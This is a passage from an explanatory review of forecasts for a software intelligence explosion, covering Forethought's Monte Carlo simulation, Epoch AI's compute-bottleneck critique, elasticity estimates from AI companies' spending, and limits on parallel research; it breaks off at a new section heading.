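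This is a problem for most estimates of software progress, which credit software with whatever improvement in ability extra compute can't explain. If a new algorithm works only because the company also bought more chips, this method counts the whole gain as software progress, and part of it would disappear on a fixed stock. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the compute for training:

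capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further doesn't increase capability until the company gets more chips. Fully automated researchers could then discover far better algorithms but be unable to use them.

But the bias towards large scale may be a result of the growth in chips. Companies that expect to have several times more compute next year have good reason to look for algorithms that work at that scale, and little reason to look for ones that get more out of their current chips. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they could work on the second kind instead, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. In that case, the historical record would understate what AI could achieve on fixed hardware.

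No leading company has had to make this switch, so there is no record of how well it would work. Forethought's factor of 9/16 is meant to allow for the same problem. If the small-scale rate were the right guide to fixed hardware, the factor would be 0.44 instead, and r would fall from 1.2 to about 0.9. That adjustment is probably too large, since the fixed hardware in the forecasts belongs to a leading company and would already be very large in quantity.

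### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for today's partly automated research to keep accelerating without more human researchers or chips, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

Their calculation traces how a small improvement in software feeds back into research. Software that is 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the better model increases research effort. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency. The feedback loop therefore sustains itself if the 0.065-point gain increases research effort by more than 1%, which is about 15% per point (1% / 0.065 ≈ 15%). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would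 have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach this threshold.

Nobody has measured the true figure. As a rough upper estimate, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview and assume that AI gave almost no benefit in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the Claude model released that month, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower, because people overestimate their own speed-up and labour is only one input to research. The calculation also combines the gain reported for Mythos Preview with the score of Opus 4.8.

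The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of software progress. With 10-fold progress a year and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The threshold equals 9% at about sevenfold progress, close to the December 2025 estimate. Self-reported productivity has also risen since. A gain of 15% per point over 16 points would be nearly 12-fold, about what staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported in METR's later assessment. But that model may well score higher than Opus 4.8, which would spread the gain over more points, and the doubts about self-reports apply here too.

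The 9% is an average since early 2025, and each new point probably adds more than the last. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped them. A loop that is too weak in 2026 could therefore become strong enough by the time AI can replace every researcher.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures can also be used to estimate how much stronger the loop could get. If a point on the index is equivalent to 35% more AI labour, it adds 15% to total research effort once AI labour makes up about half of research spending. If a point is equivalent to only 16% more, the loop falls just short even when AI labour makes up all research spending. Both values are too low if labour is a third of spending, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, but lower running costs would add a second loop that this calculation leaves out.

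## What did Forethought's simulation predict?

In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden combined their estimates of the initial speed-up, the returns and the ceiling into a forecast. It gives a 57% probability that a software intelligence explosion would fit at least three years of AI progress into one year, and an 18% probability that it would fit in at least ten years of progress.

### The scenario and the random draws

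The forecast starts when an AI company begins using ASARA for its own research. Davidson and Houlden assume that from then on, the company's stock of chips is fixed and humans never hold up the work. Nobody pauses to understand what the AI has done, check that it is safe, or assess the legal risks. They also assume that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it has in recent years. The probabilities therefore apply only if a company reaches full automation and then proceeds as fast as it can.

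The simulation has four uncertain inputs:

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Parallel-labour exponent (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden turn these ranges into probabilities with a Monte Carlo simulation. In each of many runs, the computer picks a random value for each input and works through the explosion one doubling at a time. The probability of an outcome is the share of runs in which it happens. The computer draws the distance to the ceiling uniformly from its range and the other three inputs log-uniformly, which means that each doubling within a range is equally likely. A run counts as fitting three years of progress into one if any one-year period contains that much, even if it isn't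 the first year.

The simulation measures progress in doublings of software, so the distance to the ceiling must be in doublings too. With software doubling every three months and contributing half of recent progress, one year of AI progress is eight doublings, and a ceiling 11 years away is 88 doublings away. The four doublings a year mentioned in a note in the paper are doublings of effective compute, each worth about two doublings of software. If the simulation had used four a year, the ceiling would never be more than 64 doublings away, and no run could reach ten years of progress, which takes 80.

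The simulation draws r and p independently, although p is part of the formula for r (r = p/β). Davidson and Houlden defend this by arguing that the historical evidence is about r itself. If the evidence shows that r is 2, a higher p must come with a higher β to keep r at 2.

This is a reasonable defence, but the simulation also draws the initial speed-up independently of p, which is harder to justify. Under the growth law, 900 times the research labour makes progress 900^p times faster, which is about 3 times at p = 0.15 and 59 times at p = 0.6. Linking the two inputs would probably produce more very fast explosions, because the runs with the largest initial speed-up would also accelerate most quickly whenever r was above 1.

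### The results

| Progress on fixed chips | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of AI progress | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years of AI progress | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden trust their results to at most one significant figure, so they round them to about 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. In 43% of runs, the fastest year contains less than three years of progress, and in 39% it contains between three and ten. The paper describes three years of progress in one year as probable, but the odds are not far from even.

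Two thirds of the simulation runs that fit ten years of AI progress into one year also fit that much into four months.

In the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, Finnveden explained these probabilities. If r stayed at exactly 1, software would keep its initial pace. Three years of AI progress corresponds to six years of software progress, so a speed-up of six would fit it into one year. The speed-up exceeds six in about 60% of draws. Values of r above 1 make some runs faster and values below 1 make others slower, and these effects roughly cancel out. The ceiling matters little because it is always at least six years of progress away.

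Ten years of progress in one year requires both a distant ceiling and a high r. Finnveden guessed that the ceiling would have to be at least 11 years of progress away, because progress slows near the ceiling, and that r would have to start above 1.5 so that progress had time to speed up. Half of the draws meet the first condition, about 40% meet the second, and about 20% meet both, which is close to the simulation's 18%.

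Davidson agreed with this explanation but thought the model might be too aggressive about ten years. In the model, r falls linearly, so if it starts at 4 and the ceiling is 15 orders of magnitude away, it stays above 1 for more than 11 of them. Davidson thought there was a good chance that r would really fall below 1 after only a few.

Davidson and Houlden also conclude that AI progress won't be 30 times faster, averaged over a year, "absent a major paradigm shift". Thirty years of progress in one year would require software to improve by about 30 orders of magnitude after full automation, nearly twice as many as the highest limit they consider would allow. They think such progress would more likely come from a new kind of AI that could improve enormously without much more effective compute.

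The simulation couldn't have reached any other conclusion, because no run can pass its ceiling and no ceiling is more than 16 years of progress away at the recent pace. The conclusion is therefore only as reliable as the guess about the ceiling. It also applies only to averages over a whole year. In 12% of runs, ten years of progress happens in four months, which is 30 times the recent pace.

### A run with every input at its median

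With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling of software takes about 11 days. The returns start at 1.2 and fall by about 0.014 with each doubling. The pace peaks when they reach 1, after 15 doublings and nearly five months after full automation. A doubling then takes less than nine days, and progress is a third faster than on the first day. The first 24 doublings, which together amount to three years of AI progress, take a little over seven months.

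| Year after full automation | Doublings of software | Years of AI progress | Software progress, compared with the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 4.4 | 9 times |
| Second | 11 | 1.4 | 3 times |
| Third | 4 | 0.5 | about the same |

Most of the explosion is over within a year. In the third year, r has fallen to about 0.5, and the remaining improvements are so hard to find that software improves no faster than it did when humans did the research, even though the company has vastly more research labour. Software has covered 58% of the distance to its ceiling, and at this rate of slowing it would take many more years to get close.

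This run produces three years of AI progress in one year but fails the three harder tests. Its fastest four months contain about 14 doublings, or 1.7 years of AI progress. It doesn't reach ten years of progress even in three years.

### Retraining and a gradual start

Davidson and Houlden also ran two variants to see whether more realistic assumptions would change the results.

| Version | 3 years in one year | 10 years in one year | 3 years in four months | 10 years in four months |
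|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With a gradual boost | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

In the retraining variant, each time the pace of progress doubles, developers give up one doubling of software to halve the training time. At r = 2.5 and p = 0.3, the pace would double after every five or six doublings of software without retraining, and after every six or seven with it.

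The ten-year figures are slightly higher with retraining, although it might be expected to make fast explosions less likely. Chance explains part of the difference, since Davidson and Houlden's repeat of the main simulation gave 17% instead of 18%. Progress also slows more gradually in this variant, because developers can let training take longer again as the pace falls and gain some software progress in return.

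This matters most near the ceiling. At r = 0.1, each doubling takes 6.5 times as long as the last in the main simulation, but only 1.7 times as long with retraining. Runs that reach ten years of progress have usually come close to their ceiling, so the gentler slowdown helps them most.

The gradual-boost variant starts before full automation, and the boost from AI grows steadily from 10% to the full speed-up over five years. To account for the earlier start, Davidson and Houlden raise the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and move the ceiling three years further away.

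They think these changes, rather than the gradual start, probably caused the jump from 18% to 32%. The changes raise the probability that r starts above 1 from 58% to 74%, and the probability that the ceiling is more than ten years away from 60% to 90%. Davidson has said that with the original inputs, a gradual start makes the explosion slower. The three-year figure barely changes, perhaps because the effects of the higher r and the gradual start roughly cancel out.

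The variant's equations are another reason to doubt the 32%. They apply the feedback loop at full strength from the first day, as if every doubling of software already doubled the research labour. But at that stage AI adds only 10% to the pace, and humans still do most of the work. With the variant's median inputs, progress under the published equations is fastest about a year and a half after the start, when AI's boost is only about threefold. Most of the explosion has therefore ended years before AI can replace every researcher. If the loop instead grew stronger as AI took over more of the work, the acceleration would come later, and the 32% could change a lot.

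### Limits of the model

Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't have much faith in the specific numbers. The model assumes that progress follows smooth trends, so it can't represent superhuman AI discovering a radically different way to make progress, or today's methods failing to produce further gains soon after full automation. Davidson and Houlden therefore expect it to underestimate the chances of both very large and very small explosions.

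The simulation also doesn't model how AI would improve software. It treats a better algorithm, better training data and a more efficient way of running a model as the same kind of gain, and it represents AI ability as a single number. Davidson and Houlden see no reason why this would bias the forecast in one direction, but it means the simulation can't show which kind of improvement would run out first.

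Training data could be a bottleneck. Much of the past progress came from using more of the text already available on the internet, and AI researchers have no similar source to turn to next. They would have to create new data, for example by building virtual environments for AI to practise in or by recording successful attempts at difficult tasks. This could take a lot of compute, which the company would have to divert from other uses. Davidson considers the treatment of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He also sees a possible advantage, because internet text is poorly suited to teaching many real-world tasks, and a huge AI workforce could write material aimed at the skills that models lack.

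Another commenter questioned whether extra copies are a good substitute for greater intelligence. Someone who had memorised and understood the entire internet might easily find ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would find in the same time. If so, past data on human researchers would be a poor guide to what a more intelligent AI could discover.

Davidson agreed that most of the progress would come from more intelligent AI, not from more copies. To model this, he started with small differences in ability among people. For example, if a researcher one step above average is worth three average ones, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times faster, then that step in ability also makes progress 1.5 times faster. He assumed that every further step has the same effect, even far beyond the human range.

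The model assumes that extra copies are always useful, but in reality, adding ordinary researchers would stop helping long before they could match a genius. Davidson hopes that this assumption and the model's other unrealistic one roughly cancel out. Whether they do depends on the extent to which intelligence above the human level helps research, which nobody has been able to observe.

The assumption that the stock of chips stays fixed is the only one that clearly makes the forecast conservative. Davidson expects that growing compute could make the later part of an explosion two or three times faster. He thinks growing compute would have a smaller effect on the total gain, because progress slows fairly quickly once r is below 1.

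### Does the simulation make guesses look like evidence?

On the forum LessWrong, where Davidson and Houlden also published the paper, a commenter objected that its presentation was more formal than the evidence justified. The paper is 40 pages long and uses an economic growth model and a Monte Carlo simulation. But by the commenter's count, half of the inputs to the speed-up estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and the commenter saw no justification for the estimate of p. Many people want to know how fast an explosion would be, and some might base important decisions on the answer. The commenter worried that most of them would see the probabilities without reading closely enough to notice how little evidence supports them.

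Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because he tried to estimate each input in several ways. He said that without the simulation, he would have had a worse idea of what his guesses implied, and other people couldn't have tested theirs. He considered the paper at least as well supported as earlier work on the subject, including Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. But he sympathised with the worry about false precision. He had cut some warnings from an earlier draft because reviewers found them excessive, and he now thought he should have kept them.

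Another reader compared the simulation to calculating the area of a square to ten digits when you know its side only to within 10%. This is a little unfair, since Davidson and Houlden round their results and the calculation is simple enough for Finnveden to reproduce in a few lines. The simulation neither adds errors to the guesses nor makes them more reliable, though a figure such as 18% can easily look like a measurement.

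The criticism applies much more strongly to the ten-year figure than to the three-year one. Whether three years of progress happen in one year depends mainly on the speed-up and on r. Both are very uncertain, but researchers have some data on them, and the ceiling would matter only if it were much closer than Davidson and Houlden think. Whether ten years of progress happen in one year depends directly on the ceiling, and estimates of the ceiling are mostly guesswork.

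The probabilities also don't account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong. The Monte Carlo simulation varies the inputs but uses the same equations in every run. If Jones's law fails when research labour grows 900-fold, the simulation would give the wrong answer even with perfect estimates of the four inputs.

After the discussion, Davidson removed a statement that the paper evaluates "exactly" how dramatic an explosion would be. He also added a warning at the top that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results, and described the distance to the ceiling as a "massive remaining uncertainty". The online version still gave the same forecast probabilities in October 2026.

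## Why do some Epoch AI researchers expect the loop to fade within one order of magnitude?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think Forethought's simulation is probably wrong to assume that enough research labour can make up for any shortage of compute. They describe AI research as a combination of thinking and experiments in their March 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. A company with a fixed stock of chips can multiply only the thinking. If labour replaces compute in AI research about as well as workers replace machinery in American factories, they expect the loop to fade before software has improved tenfold.

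The essay appeared in Gradient Updates, a newsletter where Epoch AI's researchers give their own opinions, so its views are those of its two authors, not the institute. Erdil wrote a month later that many of his colleagues expected powerful AI much sooner than he did. Phil Trammell, who now heads Epoch AI's economics research, thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

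### Why more researchers might not be enough

Epoch AI's earlier estimates of the returns to software research suggest that an explosion is about as likely as not if researchers' effort is the only input. Erdil and Barnett think progress also depends on experiments. Of the software fields that Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, at three to four times a year each. They acknowledge that this pattern can't show how far extra thinking could replace experiments.

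The Epoch AI researchers knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so they used Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. When the elasticity is below 1, the two inputs are complements, so adding more of one helps less and less unless the other grows too.

Erdil and Barnett also point out that programming libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools had already automated a good deal of research without dramatically accelerating it. This argument is weaker now, because METR assessed in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That gain from automation is more than marginal, though it isn't an explosion.

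The two researchers say their evidence is too low in quality to rule out an elasticity of 1 or more. They conclude only that an explosion on a fixed stock of chips should be considered unlikely by default.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, also questioned what software efficiency measures. He thinks most important innovations take large experiments to discover and work only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues later found some support for the second claim. If it is right, software would progress more slowly on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil also expects a shortage of real-world data, and he doubts that AI could do a researcher's whole job much earlier than other remote work.

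Erdil and Barnett expect AI to eventually automate much of the economy, which could then pay for more chips and data, and they think economic growth might become ten times as fast or more. They disagree with Forethought about what software could do before that happens.

### How scarce compute caps the pace

Economists describe inputs that can only partly replace each other with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. With equal weights on compute and labour, it gives

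pace = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity, and C and L are compute and labour as multiples of their levels before full automation. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed at 1, only the first half of the bracket is left, and the pace can never exceed

(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.7, the exponent is 2.33, so unlimited labour makes progress at most about 5 times faster. At 0.83, the exponent is 5 and the maximum speed-up is 32 times.

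| Research labour | Pace at elasticity 0.7 | Pace at 0.83 | Pace at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 900 times (ASARA) | 4.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million times | 5.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | no limit |

A cap of 5 would rule out even three years of AI progress in one year, because that requires software to progress six times as fast as usual. The table also leaves out crowding. If Davidson and Houlden's crowding parameter of 0.6 applies to the combined input, as in their growth law, the caps fall from 5 to 2.6 and from 32 to 8.

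The cap rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1, from 32 at 0.83 to 512 at 0.9. It also depends on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.7, giving compute two thirds of the weight, which is its share of research spending in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, lowers the cap from 5 to 2.6, while giving it one third raises the cap to 13.

Experience so far can't show which column is right, because the columns differ little until labour has grown a lot. For the 12-fold productivity gain that some of Anthropic's staff report, the formula gives a pace of 2.5, 3.0 or 3.5 at the three elasticities. The rough estimate of 2.6 from METR's assessment is too uncertain to distinguish between them.

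### How harder ideas use up the gain

At an elasticity of 0.7, replacing every researcher with ASARA raises research input to 4.5 times its old level on the first day, and further growth in labour can raise it by at most another 13%. New ideas also become harder to find as software improves, which slows progress by 16% with each doubling of software at Davidson and Houlden's median values. The extra labour can't offset this, so progress slows from the first doubling.

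Erdil and Barnett don't show how they arrived at less than an order of magnitude, and Davidson wrote that he couldn't tell. But Davidson and Houlden's growth law gives a similar figure. Suppose the loop has faded once software progresses no faster than it did before full automation. With β at 0.25, this happens after a little under a year, when software has improved nearly 50-fold by the simulation's measure, or sevenfold in training efficiency. The old pace would have brought a three- to fourfold gain in that time.

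At an elasticity of 0.83, the same calculation gives a roughly 50-fold gain in training efficiency over about a year and a half. That is more than one order of magnitude, but still a fizzle by Greenblatt's standard of 500 times the trend.

Even in this case, progress slows from the start, although the cap of 32 is still far off. Once labour has grown 900-fold, compute is so scarce that doubling labour again raises the pace by only 8%, while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it by about twice as much. At the median values, progress accelerates after full automation only if the elasticity is above roughly 0.95. If r is at the top of Forethought's range, 0.79 is enough. Forethought's median run therefore depends heavily on its choice of an elasticity of exactly 1.

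### Davidson's case against a low elasticity

Davidson replied to the Epoch AI essay in April 2025, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* He calls the shortage of compute the best objection to an explosion. He reports that economists' estimates for various industries imply maximum speeds of 2 to 100 times the present pace, but he doubts that such estimates apply to AI research.

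Economists usually estimate the elasticity of substitution from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but an explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Davidson says nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust a precise cap, though it doesn't support an elasticity of 1 any more than one of 0.7.

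Davidson also points out that elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested an explanation. A factory that suddenly gets more workers can't use them well at first, but its managers eventually find methods that suit the new mix of labour and machines. Millions of fast-thinking AIs might reorganise AI research in days or weeks instead of years. To show that thought can replace compute in principle, Davidson imagines an unlimited number of AIs working through a neural network's calculations in their heads. He doesn't think this is practical, and on a fixed stock of chips it would save no compute, since the AIs' thinking also uses compute.

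The factory estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was 6 times, already above the cap of 5. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because better researchers choose better experiments and so get more out of the same compute, an effect that the CES formula leaves out.

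Davidson puts more weight on how implausible a low cap seems for AI. A cap of five would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers joining an AI company today could make its software progress only five times faster. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, because such researchers could improve every part of the training process and learn more from each experiment. He sees much less scope for this in a washing-machine factory. These are judgements about something nobody has observed. The interviews behind Forethought's initial speed-up also support his view, but the interviewees assumed that compute would keep growing.

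His last argument is that CES describes a process limited by its weakest part, while AI companies have several routes to better AI. They might learn enough from small experiments, make large gains with scaffolding, or have AI generate training data. A shortage of compute would stop the explosion only if it blocked every route, and companies would shift their effort to whichever route it restricted least.

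Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that Forethought's value of 1 is probably a bit too high. He expects compute to matter little while AI supplies 10 to 1,000 times as much research labour as humans do, and to matter a lot once AI supplies 100,000 times as much. The claim that compute matters little holds better for a tenfold increase in labour than for a thousandfold one. With 900 times the labour, progress is a third as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 as at an elasticity of 1, and it then slows with each doubling. So over most of Davidson's range, the median run would no longer accelerate if the number of experiments stayed fixed.

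### Would better software make experiments cheaper?

Davidson also argues in a note for Forethought that the number of experiments would not stay fixed. Researchers need compute only to run experiments, and if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs to research then grow during an explosion.

This reply changes the mathematics more than any of Davidson's others. The CES function has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles the output at any elasticity. If labour and experiments both doubled whenever software did, research input would double too, and whether progress accelerated would no longer depend on the elasticity. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu agreed with Davidson's argument in an online discussion of their own work on compute bottlenecks, provided that the same improvements reduce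 the compute needed to run both experiments and AI researchers.

In practice, the number of experiments that a given amount of compute can run would probably grow more slowly than AI labour. Many experiments are training runs, and in Forethought's units, each doubling of software raises training efficiency by only half a doubling, or about 41%. With an elasticity below 1, the slower-growing input eventually limits growth, so research input would also rise by about 41% with each doubling of software. Research input rises at the same rate in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which assumes an elasticity of 1 and a fixed number of experiments, so these two simplifications roughly cancel out in their effect on acceleration.

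They don't cancel out for the initial speed-up, because experiments would not yet need less compute on the first day of full automation. At an elasticity of 0.7 and with crowding, progress would start about 2.5 times faster than before, compared with nearly 8 times in the simulation's formula. It would then accelerate slowly. The first year would bring about 12 doublings of software, or a year and a half of AI progress, which is half of what Forethought's milder test requires.

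More efficient algorithms speed up research much less if the experiments that matter are the ones close in size to the company's largest training run. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of the compute of that run. If better algorithms make every operation twice as productive, the company's best model improves, but an experiment at 1% of its scale still takes 1% of the compute, so the company can run no more of these experiments than before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* accepts this reasoning and concludes, from limited data, that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

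Davidson doubts that experiments have to be near frontier scale, because researchers might learn to predict large-scale results from ever smaller experiments. He adds that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

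This shows that progress can continue despite a falling number of large experiments while other things are growing. The largest training runs grew throughout those years, and each new scale may have allowed improvements that nobody could have found or used before. A fixed stock of chips would end that growth, which matters because Erdil argues that some innovations work only at large scale. The past decade is therefore evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, but it can't show how research would go if the stock of chips stopped growing.

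A company could also avoid the problem by pausing its work on more capable models and instead training models of the same ability with less and less compute. Each experiment would then need less compute too. But the loop would have to run on efficiency gains alone. By Forethought's figures, these gains would yield returns of only 0.4 to 0.8 even without the reduction for fixed compute, and that is too low for acceleration.

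How long the loop lasts depends heavily on whether small experiments can replace large ones. AI researchers already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. But small experiments would not reveal a method that works only in large models.

### What AI companies' spending reveals

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, one per company per year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

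They inferred the elasticity from how the companies reacted to prices. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying much more compute per researcher. If the price of compute relative to wages halves and the company then uses four times as much compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If it uses only 1.4 times as much, the elasticity is 0.5. This assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of labour and compute for the research it wants to do.

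Whitfill and Wu ran the calculation twice, once with research compute as the second input and once with the number of near-frontier experiments, which they define as research compute divided by training compute. Compute became cheaper, but training runs grew faster than its price fell, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose.

| Data | Elasticity with research compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
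|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute price adjusted for better algorithms | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two versions lead to opposite conclusions. At 2.58, labour replaces compute so easily that there is no cap on the pace. An elasticity can't be negative, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions in the paper. When they first published the results online, they leaned towards the one with near-frontier experiments, because if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate.

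The data support neither conclusion firmly. No company publishes its research compute for each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant for every company in every year, and the same series then appears on both sides of the second equation and cancels out. The estimate then depends only on whether companies had fewer staff when compute was relatively cheap, given the size of their training runs. They didn't, so the estimated elasticity is near zero.

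The estimate of 2.58 has a related weakness. With research compute set at a third of training compute, the equation treats the huge growth of training runs as a decision to replace researchers with compute. But companies also trained larger models because larger models worked better.

The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to Davidson's argument that better algorithms reduce the compute experiments need. If so, the effective price of research compute has fallen further than the price of chips, and companies have responded to it less strongly than the first calculation implied. Assuming that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, the estimated elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the adjusted results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate is now below 1, though with a standard error of about 0.1 it can't be distinguished from 1. Davidson's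 assumption would therefore allow an explosion even if the elasticity is low, but it also removes the main evidence that the elasticity is high.

The data have other problems. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. A reader calculated that the method put the cost of OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, when the company had spent at least $1 billion in 2024. An error would bias the elasticity only if its size changed over the years. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, have since asked AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. Those figures would replace the assumed third.

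### Limits on working in parallel

Even with plenty of chips, a company could fail to make productive use of a huge number of researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual growth models overlook this because they assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage however many there already are. Ho and Whitfill had criticised Jones's law for the same reason.

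Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. Today's engineers, however many there were, could not double its productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to identify an improvement, install it and test it, and they would probably need several rounds of this to make a difference. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and he includes Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, progress depends on research inputs or on this technology, whichever is scarcer.

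AI research has at least two limits of this kind. The first is that experiments have serial depth: many of their calculations can't begin until earlier ones have finished. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only faster chips or other new technology would shorten each one. The second is coordination, because researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. AI researchers should be much better at this than humans, since they can share code, logs and their entire starting knowledge. Trammell expects the limit on how many can usefully work together to make one large jump, then rise only as fast as the technology improves.

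Erdil and Barnett expect a shortage of compute, which a company could end by buying chips, and their argument fails if the elasticity is 1 or more. Trammell's limit would hold even at that elasticity, and more chips of the same kind wouldn't remove it. The limit is also stricter than Forethought's crowding parameter, which reduces the usefulness of extra researchers but never to zero.

Trammell distinguishes three cases for what happens after full automation, depending on how quickly the limit rises. Davidson and Houlden's growth law can be used to roughly quantify them. At the median values, research input grows by 41% with each doubling of software and needs to grow by about 33% to offset the fact that ideas get harder to find.

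| How fast the limit on parallel work rises | What follows | Rise with each doubling of software |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | The explosion goes ahead as in the usual models | 41% or more |
| More slowly than research inputs, but fast enough to outpace harder ideas | A slower explosion | 33% to 41% |
| Just fast enough for steady growth | Faster progress, but no lasting acceleration | about 33% |

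The margin is narrow because the median explosion barely accelerates. With a higher r, an explosion could still happen even if the limit rose much more slowly than research inputs.

Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed time and measuring how much progress each group makes. At some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that size changes. Fixing the time matters because a longer project would also use up the easy improvements, and the results would mix that effect with the effect of duplicated work. He also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT to see whether researchers could have found them at the same time or each depended on the ones before.

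Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. His limit applies to the number of researchers, and automation could speed up research in other ways. Each AI could become more intelligent, and AI researchers won't leave to found competing companies. Developers might also make a team of AIs more varied in how they think than any human team, although today's copies of a model tend to share the same biases. He mainly concludes that historical growth rates are not enough to predict an explosion, especially its timing.

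### How far apart are the odds?

Only Erdil among these Epoch AI writers gives his own probability for rapid progress on nearly fixed hardware. In his April 2025 essay, he gives about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress will become ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months in the next decade, while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He calls his arguments against an explosion not very strong, and thinks that if they failed, an explosion would be about as likely as not.

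Erdil's 10% is much lower than Forethought's probabilities partly because it includes the chance that AI won't automate all AI research within ten years, whereas Forethought's simulation begins with that research already automated. He gives only a 30% chance that AI will be able to do all remote work within ten years, and doesn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate. If the acceleration requires AI that can do all remote work, his figures imply a probability of about a third once such AI exists.

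Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware. Five orders of magnitude a year is ten times the recent pace of software progress. Erdil's forecast has the same speed, but Davidson's scenario requires it to last for most of a year instead of a few months. The two estimates overlap, and Davidson wrote that he could not easily tell whether he and the Epoch AI researchers disagreed about the outcome.

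A more recent estimate is higher but leaves out Erdil and Barnett's main objection. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli finds that progress explodes in 49% of his simulations, with a central estimate of 1.07 for the returns on efficiency, barely above the threshold of 1. His model includes the compute for running AI researchers but not for their experiments. His result is therefore close to the even odds Erdil and Barnett started with, before allowing for a shortage of experiments.

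## How many months do milestone-based forecasts allow?

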